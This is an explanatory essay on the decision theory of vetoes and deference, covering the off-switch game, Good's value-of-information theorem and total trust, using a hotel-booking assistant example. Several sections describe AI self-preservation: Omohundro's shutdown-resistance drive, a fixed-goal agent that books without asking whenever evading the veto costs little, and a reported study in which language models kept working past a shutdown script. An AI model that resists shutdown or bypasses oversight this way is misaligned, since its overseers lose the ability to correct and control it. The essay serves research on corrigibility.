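# When an agent should accept a veto, and when a principal should keep one

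## Acting, asking and being overruled

A veto is the power to stop an action that someone else has proposed, so that nothing is done. Employers hold vetoes over their staff, boards hold them over managers, and the people who run an AI system hold one over it as long as its off switch works. Decision theorists and AI safety researchers study when a veto is useful, using two terms from economics. The *principal* is the person or body the agent acts for. The *agent* proposes the action and carries it out, and may be an AI system, an employee, or the principal at a later date.

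In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) asks whether an AI assistant that is unsure what its employer wants would let her overrule it. In the paper's example, which goes back to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob could book its employer, Alice, into an expensive hotel. Rob works for Alice's benefit but does not know her tastes well enough to be sure whether she would love the hotel or be appalled at the price.

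### Four ways to divide a decision

Alice can choose a hotel without consulting Rob, or ask Rob for a recommendation and then choose. She can also let Rob go ahead unless she says no, or leave the decision entirely to Rob and learn the choice from the booking confirmation.

| Arrangement | Who picks the hotel | If Alice never says a word |
|---|---|---|
| Alice decides alone | Alice | No booking |
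| Alice takes advice and decides | Alice, after hearing Rob | No booking |
| Rob acts subject to Alice's veto | Rob, unless Alice refuses | Rob books |
| Alice delegates fully | Rob | Rob books |

The right-hand column separates advice from a veto. If Alice ignores a recommendation, it lapses, but if she ignores a proposal she could veto, it goes through. This difference matters a good deal to a busy employer, though it disappears in the simplest theoretical models, where the principal always answers. A veto also gives Alice less control than making the decision herself, because she can turn down the hotel Rob found but can't get a better one just by refusing.

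Rob *defers* if it proposes the booking and goes ahead only if Alice does not veto it. It *acts outright* if it books without giving her the chance to veto. Rob can act outright even when Alice believes she has a veto, for instance by paying for a non-refundable room at three in the morning. So her veto depends on how Rob behaves as well as on what she has told it to do.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. For today's software, it adopts the five levels of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver holds a veto, since at that level the agent seeks approval for consequential actions, and the user can specify beforehand when it has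 to ask. An observer can step in only by using an emergency off switch and has activity logs to go on, which amounts to a veto over whatever the observer notices in time.

The label "approver" can mislead, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the approver as someone the agent needs only when it hits a blocker it cannot resolve on its own. A user in that position has no veto over steps the agent finds easy, which can include booking the wrong hotel.

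### Accepting a veto and keeping one

Whether Rob should accept Alice's veto and whether Alice should keep it require separate calculations, though people often treat them as one question. The first depends on how sure Rob is of Alice's tastes, how far it can rely on her reply, and whether the room will still be free when she answers. The second depends on how good Rob's choices are, how much of Alice's day the requests take up, and whether she would catch the bad ones.

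An agent and its principal can disagree about whether the agent should ask first. Suppose Alice's human assistant knows that every cheaper hotel is an hour from the conference. He may expect to do worse by asking, since Alice will look at the price and refuse. But Alice cannot tell him from a careless assistant who is just as confident, so she may be right to insist that he ask. Conversely, an assistant may be happy to check every detail with an employer who is sick of answering.

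Human and artificial agents give a principal different reasons for wanting a veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares the human in its model to a company and the robot to an employee, but notes that an employee may want things the company does not. An artificial agent need not have conflicting interests. It goes wrong because nobody can write down in advance a goal that produces the right behaviour in every situation. Alice might therefore want a veto over a human assistant in case the assistant collects loyalty points at her expense, whereas she wants one over Rob because her own instructions have gaps.

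The same problem can arise with only one person. Suppose Alice plans a June trip in March, without an assistant. If she takes the non-refundable rate, she acts outright. If she pays a little more for a room she can cancel, her June self holds a veto over her March plan and will know things she doesn't know in March, such as whether the meeting is still on. Like Rob, Alice has to ask in March whether the other party's extra knowledge is worth waiting for and whether the other party will use it well. To answer, she has to predict a choice she is not yet making. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* sets out the orthodox advice for decisions in stages, which is to work backwards by forecasting what the later self will choose, then treating that forecast as fixed when choosing now.

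The question of when a principal should keep a veto also applies to a person's present and later selves. Someone who expects to be weak-willed in June may lock up the holiday money in March. The present self is then a principal who declines to delegate to the later self, who is the agent.

### Credence, expected utility and conditionalization

To compare these options, Rob needs a way to weigh what it does not know. A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, here for Alice. Neth sets the utility of no booking at zero and spreads Rob's uncertainty about the booking's utility evenly from −40 to 60. Four tenths of that range lies below zero, so Rob has a credence of 0.4 that Alice would be worse off with the hotel and 0.6 that she would be better off. The same spread gives Rob a credence of 0.3 that the booking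 is worth more than 30 to her.

The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by the agent's credences. If Alice is better off with the hotel, she gains 30 on average, the midpoint between 0 and 60. If she is worse off, she loses 20 on average. The expected utility of booking is therefore

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 18 − 8 = 10.

Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. If the only options are to book the room or do nothing, an agent that maximizes expected utility books it, despite a 40 per cent chance that Alice will wish it had not. It would do the same if it were certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10 to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the goal does not change such an agent's behaviour if the agent cannot learn more about the goal. The spread from −40 to 60 starts to matter once Rob can learn more about the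 hotel's value to Alice.

Under *conditionalization*, the standard rule for updating on evidence, an agent that learns E replaces its credence in A with its earlier credence in A conditional on E, which is p(A and E) / p(E). Suppose, with made-up figures, that Rob finds an old email in which Alice complains about the price of a similar hotel. Rob thinks such an email had a 0.5 chance of turning up if she would dislike this booking, and a 0.1 chance if she would like it. Before reading the email, Rob's credence that she would dislike the booking *and* that such an email would turn up was 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Its credence that she would like the booking and that such an email would turn up was 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The email had a total probability of 0.26, so Rob's new credence that she would dislike the booking is 0.20 / 0.26, or about 0.77.

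If the complaint changes only the probability that Alice would like the hotel, and not how strongly she would feel about it, the expected utility of booking falls to about 0.23 × 30 − 0.77 × 20, or roughly −8.5, so Rob should no longer book the room. If Rob had booked before reading the email, the information would have come too late to help. A plain "no" from Alice would also be evidence that she would dislike the hotel, and probably better evidence than an old email.

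The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has given one well-known reason to think that an AI system would reason like this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he appeals to a theorem from economics that others can exploit any agent unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability behind conditionalization. In his example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will spend time and money going round in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro grants that competition corrects only those weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting, but he expects that a system able to rewrite itself will look for the rest and remove them.

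Neth is rightly more guarded, because nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like "maximize expected utility". It is safest to read the calculations as describing what an agent would do if it reasoned this way. How closely a given system fits that description is a separate empirical question.

### Why an agent might resist a veto

So far Rob has been working for Alice's benefit. Many designs instead give an agent a fixed goal, and the agent can then have a reason to resist anyone who might interrupt it. The best-known statement of this argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which describes "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is self-protection. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being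 turned off would end its chess playing, so any action that allows this scores very badly against its goal, even if nobody programmed in a fear of death.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Russell with a short version of the same point, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he argues that a machine whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't carry out the directive once someone switches it off.

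Suppose Rob's designers had instead given it the fixed goal of getting Alice into that hotel, with success worth 10 whatever she thinks of the place. If this Rob expects her to veto the booking with probability 0.3, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to it. Booking without her knowledge is worth 10 minus whatever it loses by evading her, so it will evade her whenever that loss is below 3. Alice's reasons for refusing don't enter the calculation. Her veto is only a risk with some probability, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of switch-off to a lightning strike.

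The sum also implies that even a single-minded agent will leave the switch alone if a veto is unlikely enough or the losses from getting round it are large enough.

Many writers take the argument to be general because nothing in it is specific to hotels, coffee or chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a means of this sort a *convergent instrumental goal*, which is something that would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists self-preservation as perhaps the most obvious example.

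Some philosophers dispute how general the motive to resist is. Gallow shows that if an agent's desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, we should think it no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival, although he finds some bias towards preserving its desires and keeping later choices open. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may also have goals that count against resisting, such as respect for human preferences. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for convergence first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

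There is also some experimental evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to keep answering between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An added instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down.

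The first result fits the chess-robot argument, since the models had a task and the shutdown cut it short. But clearer wording removed most of the resistance, so unclear instructions explain the behaviour at least as well as a settled motive does. All three models have since had successors, and a single low-stakes task provides little evidence of how any system would behave when the stakes are high.

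Russell's proposed remedy was to build machines whose only purpose is to realize human values and which start out uncertain what those values are. A coffee robot built this way can benefit from a working off switch, because a person reaching for it tells the robot that it was about to do something they did not want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this proposal into the off-switch game, a model in which a robot chooses whether to act without asking, switch itself off or defer to a human.

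## The off-switch game

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a human, and lasts one round. The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel, and moves first. It can act outright, switch itself off or defer. If it defers, the human can approve the action or veto it by switching the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count anything that bypasses human oversight as acting outright, including disabling the switch.

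The action has utility U to the human, and she gets 0 if the robot ends up switched off. The 0 is only a reference point, so U measures how much better or worse off she is with the action than with the robot off.

| Robot's choice | If the human would veto | If the human would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Act outright | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Both players share these payoffs, because the robot's only aim is to maximize the human's utility. The human knows U, but the robot has only credences about it. She can't write her preferences down accurately, so the robot has to infer what it can about U from whether she says yes or no.

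The robot decides whether the human gets a say, which may seem odd. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, raised this with Hadfield-Menell in an interview (Filan, 2021). Hadfield-Menell answered that the model is meant to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so bypassing oversight has to be one of the options.

### What a veto is worth to the robot

Before it moves, the robot can split the possibilities into those where the human would approve and those where she would veto. The expected utility of acting outright is the sum of the two parts:

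E[U] = Pr(approval) × E[U given approval] + Pr(veto) × E[U given veto].

Here Pr is the robot's credence and E is the expected value. Deferring leaves the approval part as it is and replaces the veto part with 0, because nothing happens after a veto. Switching off replaces both parts with 0. Subtracting gives

value of deferring − value of acting outright = −Pr(veto) × E[U given veto]

value of deferring − value of switching off = Pr(approval) × E[U given approval].

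The robot therefore does better by deferring than by acting outright exactly when there is some chance that the human will veto the action, and learning of the veto would make the robot expect the action to be bad. It can think a veto unlikely and still expect the action to be good on balance. But if it would still want to go ahead after learning that she had vetoed the action, it expects to do worse by giving her the chance.

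Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the robot's incentive to defer, meaning the advantage of deferring over the better of the two alternatives. Δ is therefore the smaller of the two differences above.

Nothing in this derivation depends on the shape of the robot's credences or on how sensible the human is. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reach a similar formula by sorting the cases according to whether the action is good or bad and whether the human judges it correctly. In their version, deferring is worth

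Pr(good) × Pr(she approves a good action) × average gain + Pr(bad) × Pr(she approves a bad action) × average loss,

where the average loss is a negative number. (Their theorem as printed has the probability that she *rejects* a bad action in the second half, but their proof has the right one.) This formula takes the average gain over all good actions, so it is accurate only if the human is just as likely to approve a slightly good action as a wonderful one, and likewise for bad actions. The identity above avoids that restriction, because E[U given veto] already takes account of which actions she tends to refuse.

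Wängberg and colleagues also point out that the game covers any situation where an agent can leave a decision to a human. The subtraction also works for an employee who wants what is best for the firm, or for Alice deciding in March whether to let herself cancel the trip in June.

### Theorem 1

Suppose the human approves whenever U is zero or more and vetoes whenever U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a rational policy, and their Theorem 1 has two parts:

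1. If the human follows a rational policy, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting outright or switching itself off.
2. If the robot also gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

A rational human vetoes only when U is negative, so if a veto is possible, deferring beats acting outright by −Pr(veto) × E[U given veto], a positive amount. If the robot is sure there will be no veto, the two options tie. The human approves only when U is zero or more, so the expected value of deferring, Pr(approval) × E[U given approval], is never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives some probability to U being above zero. Switching off is worth zero. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting outright or switching off, and it is better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being on each side of zero.

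A robot that defers to a rational human gets U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. These are the best results available in each case, so no other strategy in the game can do better.

A robot in this position has no reason to switch itself off either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues. That attempt adjusted a robot's utility function and could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

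In the hotel booking example, Rob's credences about U are spread evenly from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers to a rational Alice, it expects her to veto with probability 0.4, and the hotels she would veto are worth −20 on average. Deferring therefore adds 0.4 × 20 = 8, for a total of 18. Calculating from the approvals gives the same total, since Alice approves with probability 0.6 and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average.

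Neth also considers a case in which Rob is much more confident, with credences spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking outright is then worth 40. Alice would veto with probability 0.1, and the hotels she vetoed would be worth −5 on average, so deferring adds only 0.5 and is worth 40.5.

Halving Rob's credence that the hotel is bad cuts the gain from deferring to a quarter. In both of Neth's cases, the range is 100 wide. If Rob's credence is q, the range starts at −100q and the average bad hotel is worth −50q, so deferring beats booking by q × 50q = 50q². The table adds three more ranges to Neth's two.

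| Range of U | Credence that the hotel is bad | Book outright | Defer | Gain over the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −70 to 30 | 0.7 | −20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| −50 to 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 0.4 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.1 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 0.01 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

In the top row, Rob would rather do nothing than book outright, so the gain of 4.5 is measured against doing nothing. Deferring still helps because Alice might say yes to a hotel that Rob would have given up on. The gain is largest when Rob expects booking and doing nothing to be equally good, and it shrinks as he favors either one more strongly.

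The gain from deferring also depends on how widely Rob's credences are spread. If they follow a bell curve centred on 10, deferring adds about 0.8 to the value of booking outright when the standard deviation is 10, about 4.0 when it is 20, and about 11.5 when it is 40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same pattern for bell curves in general. The incentive to defer rises as the robot becomes less certain and falls as the action's expected utility moves away from zero.

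They stress that the argument for deferring works even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. That is true, but the gain from deferring can be very small. In the bottom row of the table, where Rob is 99 per cent confident, Rob expects to gain only 0.005 by asking, on a booking worth 49, so even a very small reason not to ask would outweigh it.

### Random vetoes and certain robots

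The incentive to defer disappears if the human's answer has nothing to do with U. Suppose Alice still vetoes four bookings in ten, but picks them by lottery. Rob would learn nothing about the hotel from a veto, so E[U given veto] equals E[U], which is 10. Deferring now reduces Rob's expected payoff by 0.4 × 10 = 4, to 6. It was worth 18 in the original example, with the same expected number of vetoes.

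A random veto also wouldn't help if the booking looked bad. With an expected utility of −10, deferring would be worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6, and Rob would do better to switch itself off. Deferring to a random veto can at best tie with one of the alternatives. The lesson Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw for design is that a robot will never see an advantage in deferring to the human if it treats her as just another part of its surroundings, liable to interfere at some fixed rate.

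A robot that is certain of U has no positive incentive to defer either, even if the human is reliable. Suppose Rob is sure that U equals some number u, and expects Alice to approve with probability p. Deferring is worth p × u, and the better alternative is worth u if u is positive and 0 if it is negative. From the definition of Δ,

if u is zero or more, Δ = p × u − u = −(1 − p) × u

if u is negative, Δ = p × u − 0 = p × u.

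Neither line can be above zero. Δ reaches zero only if Alice is certain to approve a good action and veto a bad one, or if u is zero. Except when u is zero, a robot that is certain of U is willing to defer only to a perfectly rational human, as the paper's corollary to Theorem 1 states. Equation 4, which is given in support of the corollary, appears to have its two cases swapped. As printed, it implies that a robot that is certain of U would never have a reason to avoid deferring, which contradicts the corollary.

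This willingness is fragile because it depends on asking and booking being worth the same. If Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 and Alice is certain to approve, both are worth 10. If she has a 5 per cent chance of refusing by mistake, asking is worth 9.5, so Rob books without asking.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in a version of the game where the human first communicates her preferences and the robot uses this communication to estimate her utilities. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about her utilities. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty.

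That is sensible advice, but uncertainty alone is not enough. Suppose Rob's credences are spread evenly from 5 to 15. Rob doesn't know how much Alice will like the hotel, but it is sure that she will like it. A perfectly rational Alice would never veto the booking, so Rob would gain nothing by asking. If she sometimes refused by mistake, asking would be worse than booking. A robot has an incentive to defer only if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad and the human's answer helps settle that. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan much the same two conditions: the robot is unsure how to evaluate its action, and it knows that the person's behaviour is evidence about how to do so.

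### The cost of too much uncertainty

If uncertainty makes a robot more willing to defer, a designer might add some deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs robots for customers she has never met. She knows from market research how the customers' utilities are distributed, and each robot will receive a rough estimate of its own customer's utility. She can make the robots more uncertain than they should be by programming them to treat these estimates as less accurate than they are.

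In the paper's calculation, the utilities and the errors in the estimates both follow bell curves. The average value to customers is highest when the robot is as uncertain as the evidence warrants, meaning as uncertain as it would be after updating on the estimate with the true error rate. Uncertainty beyond that point further increases the robot's incentive to defer but reduces the value to customers. This trade-off is steeper for robots with more actions to choose from.

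Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that customers lose from a robot's extra doubt because the robot also has to choose what to propose. A completely uncertain robot can't pick a good proposal, and a human with only a veto can't pick one for it. If there is only one possible action, and asking a reliable human has no drawback, the robot should defer anyway, and extra doubt does no harm.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Rob can propose one of two hotels. Alice would value one at 50 and the other at −5, and Rob has a clue that points to the right one nine times out of ten. If Rob judges the clue's reliability correctly, it proposes the hotel the clue points to. Alice approves the good hotel and vetoes the bad one, so she gets 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average. Rob gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 by asking.

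Now suppose the designer has programmed Rob to treat the clue as worthless and choose between the hotels by tossing a coin. Rob's gain from asking rises to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, five times as much as before. But Alice now gets only 0.5 × 50 = 25 on average, because half the time she vetoes a bad hotel and ends up with no booking. With ten hotels and only one good one, she would get 5 on average if Rob picked at random, and 45 if it followed a clue that was still right nine times out of ten.

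Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one won't achieve much. Avoiding overconfidence matters more for safety, and it is also harder. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the methods available at the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems advanced enough to pose a threat. He did not expect building current systems as solutions to games like this one to meaningfully reduce existential risk, though he thought the models were useful for identifying which research was worth doing.

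### The assumptions behind the theorem

Theorem 1 relies on five assumptions. The first is that the human is reliable, meaning she vetoes every bad action and approves every good one. The identity requires only that the robot expect the actions she vetoes to be bad on average. Occasional mistakes therefore don't necessarily remove the robot's incentive to defer, but they do remove the guarantee.

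The robot must also have no private information about how good the action is. The game ensures this by giving the human full knowledge of U. But suppose Rob, like the human assistant in the earlier example, knows how far away the cheaper hotels are and Alice doesn't. E[U given veto] can then be positive even though her reasoning is flawless. Private information on the human's side, by contrast, makes an off switch useful even if the robot knows her utility function perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot could still lack a fact that she has, and set off on a course that she knows to be disastrous.

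The robot also needs a correct model. Every probability in the identity is the robot's own, so the calculation shows only whether the robot expects to gain from deferring. If Rob wrongly believes that Alice refuses bookings at random, it will book without asking, however good her judgement is. If it is wrongly certain that she wouldn't dislike the hotel, it will see nothing to gain from asking.

The theorem also assumes that the robot chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case could rank the same options differently. Neth adds that the agent must be certain it will update by conditionalization. This requirement matters most if the robot has to work out for itself what to do after a refusal, because a veto that cuts the power leaves the robot no updating to do.

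Finally, asking has to cause no delay or bother. In Rob's original example, he should defer if the delay and bother come to less than 8 units, but in the confident example the limit is only half a unit. Some of this burden falls on the human. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that people may have to think hard to discover what they want, which takes time and can be psychologically taxing, so even an ideal assistant would stop short of learning everything about their preferences. Neth points out that a proposal might also change Alice's preferences. Rob could then have a reason to make her easier to please, and leaving her in charge of the off switch would not prevent that.

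Even when all five assumptions hold, the model leaves out any other way for the robot to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to act. The robot could not do better this way than by deferring to a rational human who answers without delay or effort, since deferring already secures the best available result. But it might well do better if the human is slow or makes mistakes.

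## Deciding now or leaving it to a better-informed later self

Rob gains from deferring because Alice's answer reaches it before it books and depends on how good the hotel is. An agent can sometimes get the same benefit alone, by finding something out before it chooses. Rob could search Alice's old emails before booking, and Alice can wait until June to decide on her June trip. Either way, the agent leaves the choice to a later self who will know more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, under certain conditions, an agent should never expect to lose by doing so.

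### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can pick one of several options now, or first run a free experiment and then pick from the same options. By Good's theorem, choosing after the experiment has at least as much expected utility as choosing now, and strictly more if some possible result would make another option better than the one the agent would pick now. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

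For each result k and option j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k. An agent that chooses now has to pick one option for all the results together, while an agent that waits can pick a different option for each:

value of choosing now = the largest, over options j, of Σₖ g(k, j)

value of choosing later = Σₖ (the largest, over options j, of g(k, j)).

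After any result, the later self can still pick today's best option, j\*, and will switch only if another option is better given that result. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least g(k, j\*), so the sum is at least the value of choosing now. The two values are equal only if j\* would still be a best choice after every possible result.

Rob's email search is an example of the proof. Rob thought the probability of finding a complaint about a similar hotel was 0.26, and that finding one would make the booking a bad idea. Each cell in the table is a value of g, with the totals on the right.

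| Option | Complaint turns up | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | −2.2 | 12.2 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever is better | 0 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

Booking at once is worth 10 and searching first is worth 12.2. The difference, 2.2, is the *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. Alice's yes or no is worth more to Rob, 8, since asking her raised the total from 10 to 18.

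The theorem about rational humans in the off-switch game is a special case of Good's theorem, with two options and Alice's answer as the experiment. With more options, a veto no longer makes full use of her knowledge. In the two-hotel example, she got 45 on average with a veto, but she would get 50 if Rob could find out which hotel she preferred before proposing one.

### What the proof takes for granted

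The experiment must use up nothing the agent values and must leave the options and the facts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Rob's search would go wrong in the same way if the last room sold while Rob was reading.

Skyrms also points out that the proof requires the agent to be not only rational but *certain* that it will update by conditionalization and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. He gives an example of each part failing. A prisoner of Khan, the *Star Trek* villain, firmly believes that Khan is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. A compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst option available.

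If Rob expected to turn into a compulsive loser after the search, it would expect to book if it found a complaint and do nothing if it didn't. Searching would be worth −2.2, so Rob should book now and take the 10. The information is as good as before, but Rob has no use for it in the hands of that later self. (Some agents that meet both of Skyrms's requirements still have reason to refuse free information, because their theory of choice or of credence differs from the one Good used.)

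### From learning to deferring

Good's proof treats learning as becoming certain of some result, such as "there is a complaint in the inbox". Learning is often vaguer. After a phone call, Alice might be more doubtful about the June meeting without being able to name anything she found out.

Skyrms shows that the theorem covers these cases too, as long as the agent regards the coming change in its credences as learning. Regarding the change as learning means that if the agent supposes it will end up with a particular credence in some claim, its current credence on that supposition is the same. If Alice supposes that after the call she will be 60 per cent confident that the meeting is on, her current confidence on that supposition is also 60 per cent. Khan's prisoner doesn't meet this condition for the credences he expects to have.

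The proof is easiest to see on a graph of expected utility against Alice's credence that the meeting is on, where each option is a straight line. Her best available expected utility follows the top edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards. Learning moves her from her original credence to one of several possible credences, which average out at the original. Because the edge bends upwards, her best expected utility averaged over those possible credences is at least as high as it was at the original one.

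This argument also works if the better-informed credences belong to someone other than Alice, such as a doctor or a weather forecaster. Philosophers call the general condition *Reflection*. Under this condition, if the principal supposes that the expert has certain credences, the principal adopts them on that supposition. In symbols, if π is the principal's credences and P is the expert's, then π(A given P = ρ) = ρ(A) for every claim A and every set of credences ρ.

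A principal who satisfies Reflection should be content to let the expert make any decision for her, provided he wants what she wants. If she learned his credences, she would adopt them, whatever they were, and would then rate his choice at least as highly as any other.

### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that Reflection is too demanding. It fails when the expert might be *modest*, meaning not certain that his own credences are the expert ones.

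Suppose Alice wants to defer to the better informed of two forecasters, Ben and Carla, but doesn't know which of them it is. They don't know either. Ben is 70 per cent confident that he is the better informed. Carla is 60 per cent confident that she is, which leaves Ben with 40 per cent. Now Alice learns that the better-informed forecaster has a credence of 0.7 that Ben is the better informed. Only Ben has that credence, so she becomes certain that it is Ben. Reflection would have her credence stop at 0.7. (The numbers come from Dorst and colleagues, though the forecasters do not.)

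The same thing happens with any modest expert. Anyone who supposes that the expert has credences ρ is, on that supposition, certain that he has them. A modest expert with credences ρ isn't certain that he has them, so nobody who makes this supposition can match his credence in every claim.

A popular repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the credences the expert would have if he learned that he was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this requirement is too weak. Suppose instead that each forecaster is 80 per cent confident that the *other* is better informed, and that either would become certain of the truth if told it. Alice can then satisfy New Reflection while having a credence of 0.5 that each forecaster is the better informed. But suppose she must bet on which one is, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she lets the better-informed forecaster place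 the bet, that forecaster will back the other and she will lose 1, whereas her expected winnings from tossing a coin are 0.

### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose defining deference in terms of decisions. A principal defers to an expert, in their sense, if she expects to do at least as well by letting his credences settle *any* decision as by using her own. They compare such deference to giving someone power of attorney.

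They then prove that this is equivalent to a condition on credences, which they call *total trust*. The principal totally trusts the expert if, whenever she learns that he expects a quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. This must hold for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E_π[X given that the expert expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

The threshold lets the condition apply to modest experts. Learning that Ben's credence is at least 0.7 may push Alice's above 0.7, and total trust allows this because it sets only a lower limit.

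A principal needs total trust because, if it fails for some X, there is a value t such that she expects X to be less than t even after learning that the expert expects it to be at least t. Suppose he chooses for her between X and a fixed payment just below t. He will take X when he expects it to be at least t, but in those cases she would expect more from the payment. She would therefore do better to take the payment herself than to let him choose.

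The converse is less obvious. Suppose there is a decision where the principal would rather pick some option herself than leave it to the expert. She then expects that option to improve on the expert's choice. If she totally trusts him, there must be some case where he too expects an improvement on "whatever the expert chooses", which is possible because a modest expert is unsure what the expert will choose. Take the case and the option for which he expects the largest improvement, and call its size t. Whenever he expects that option to bring an improvement of at least t, it must be his own top choice, since a better one would promise an even larger improvement. But then he is about to choose it, and the real improvement is zero. On learning that he expected at least t, she should expect zero, so she does not totally trust him after all. (Ties between options need extra work, which the paper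 does in an appendix.)

A principal can trust an expert about every *claim* and still not want him to decide for her. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possible states, where a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 and the principal's credences are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She passes a slightly weaker test that applies the same idea to probabilities alone. The expert expects the gamble to pay 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, so he always accepts it. The principal expects it to lose 0.26 and would rather refuse.

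Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply the theorem to people who delegate to AI systems. In their simplest example, the principal has a credence of 0.5 in each of two states, a and b, and must bet on one. She gets 1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong, so deciding alone has an expected value of 0. The agent shares her preferences. In state a its credence in a is 0.8, and in state b its credence in b is 0.9.

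| True state | Agent's expected payoff from betting on a | Agent's expected payoff from betting on b | Agent bets on | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | −0.6 | a | 1 |
| b | −0.8 | 0.8 | b | 1 |

Delegating is worth 1, the maximum possible. The agent is never certain of the state, but it always considers the true state the most likely, which is enough to choose the right bet.

The principal also totally trusts this agent. Suppose the agent's estimate of some quantity reaches t in state a but not in state b. The estimate it makes in a gives more weight to the quantity's value in a than the estimate it makes in b does, so the quantity must be higher in a than in b, and its value in a must be at least as high as the estimate made there. When the principal learns that the estimate reached t, she therefore learns that the state is a, where the quantity is at least t. The same argument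 applies if the estimate reaches t only in b. If the estimate reaches t in both states, she learns nothing, but her own estimate is a weighted average of the agent's two possible estimates, so it reaches t as well.

Total trust is a demanding condition, and Herrmann and colleagues think that principals rarely have it in practice. They show that less trust is enough if the principal delegates only one kind of decision. In their example, she will face a bet on rain at odds she does not yet know, and her own credence in rain is 0.5. She knows that the agent is underconfident, with a credence of 0.6 when it is going to rain and 0.4 when it isn't. If a bet that pays 1 for rain costs 0.5, the agent buys it exactly when rain is coming. This earns her 0.25 on average, whereas deciding alone would earn her nothing on average. At a price of 0.9, the agent turns down the bet even when rain is coming,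 but she would have turned it down too. She never does worse by delegating these bets, even though she would often disagree with the agent if she knew its credence.

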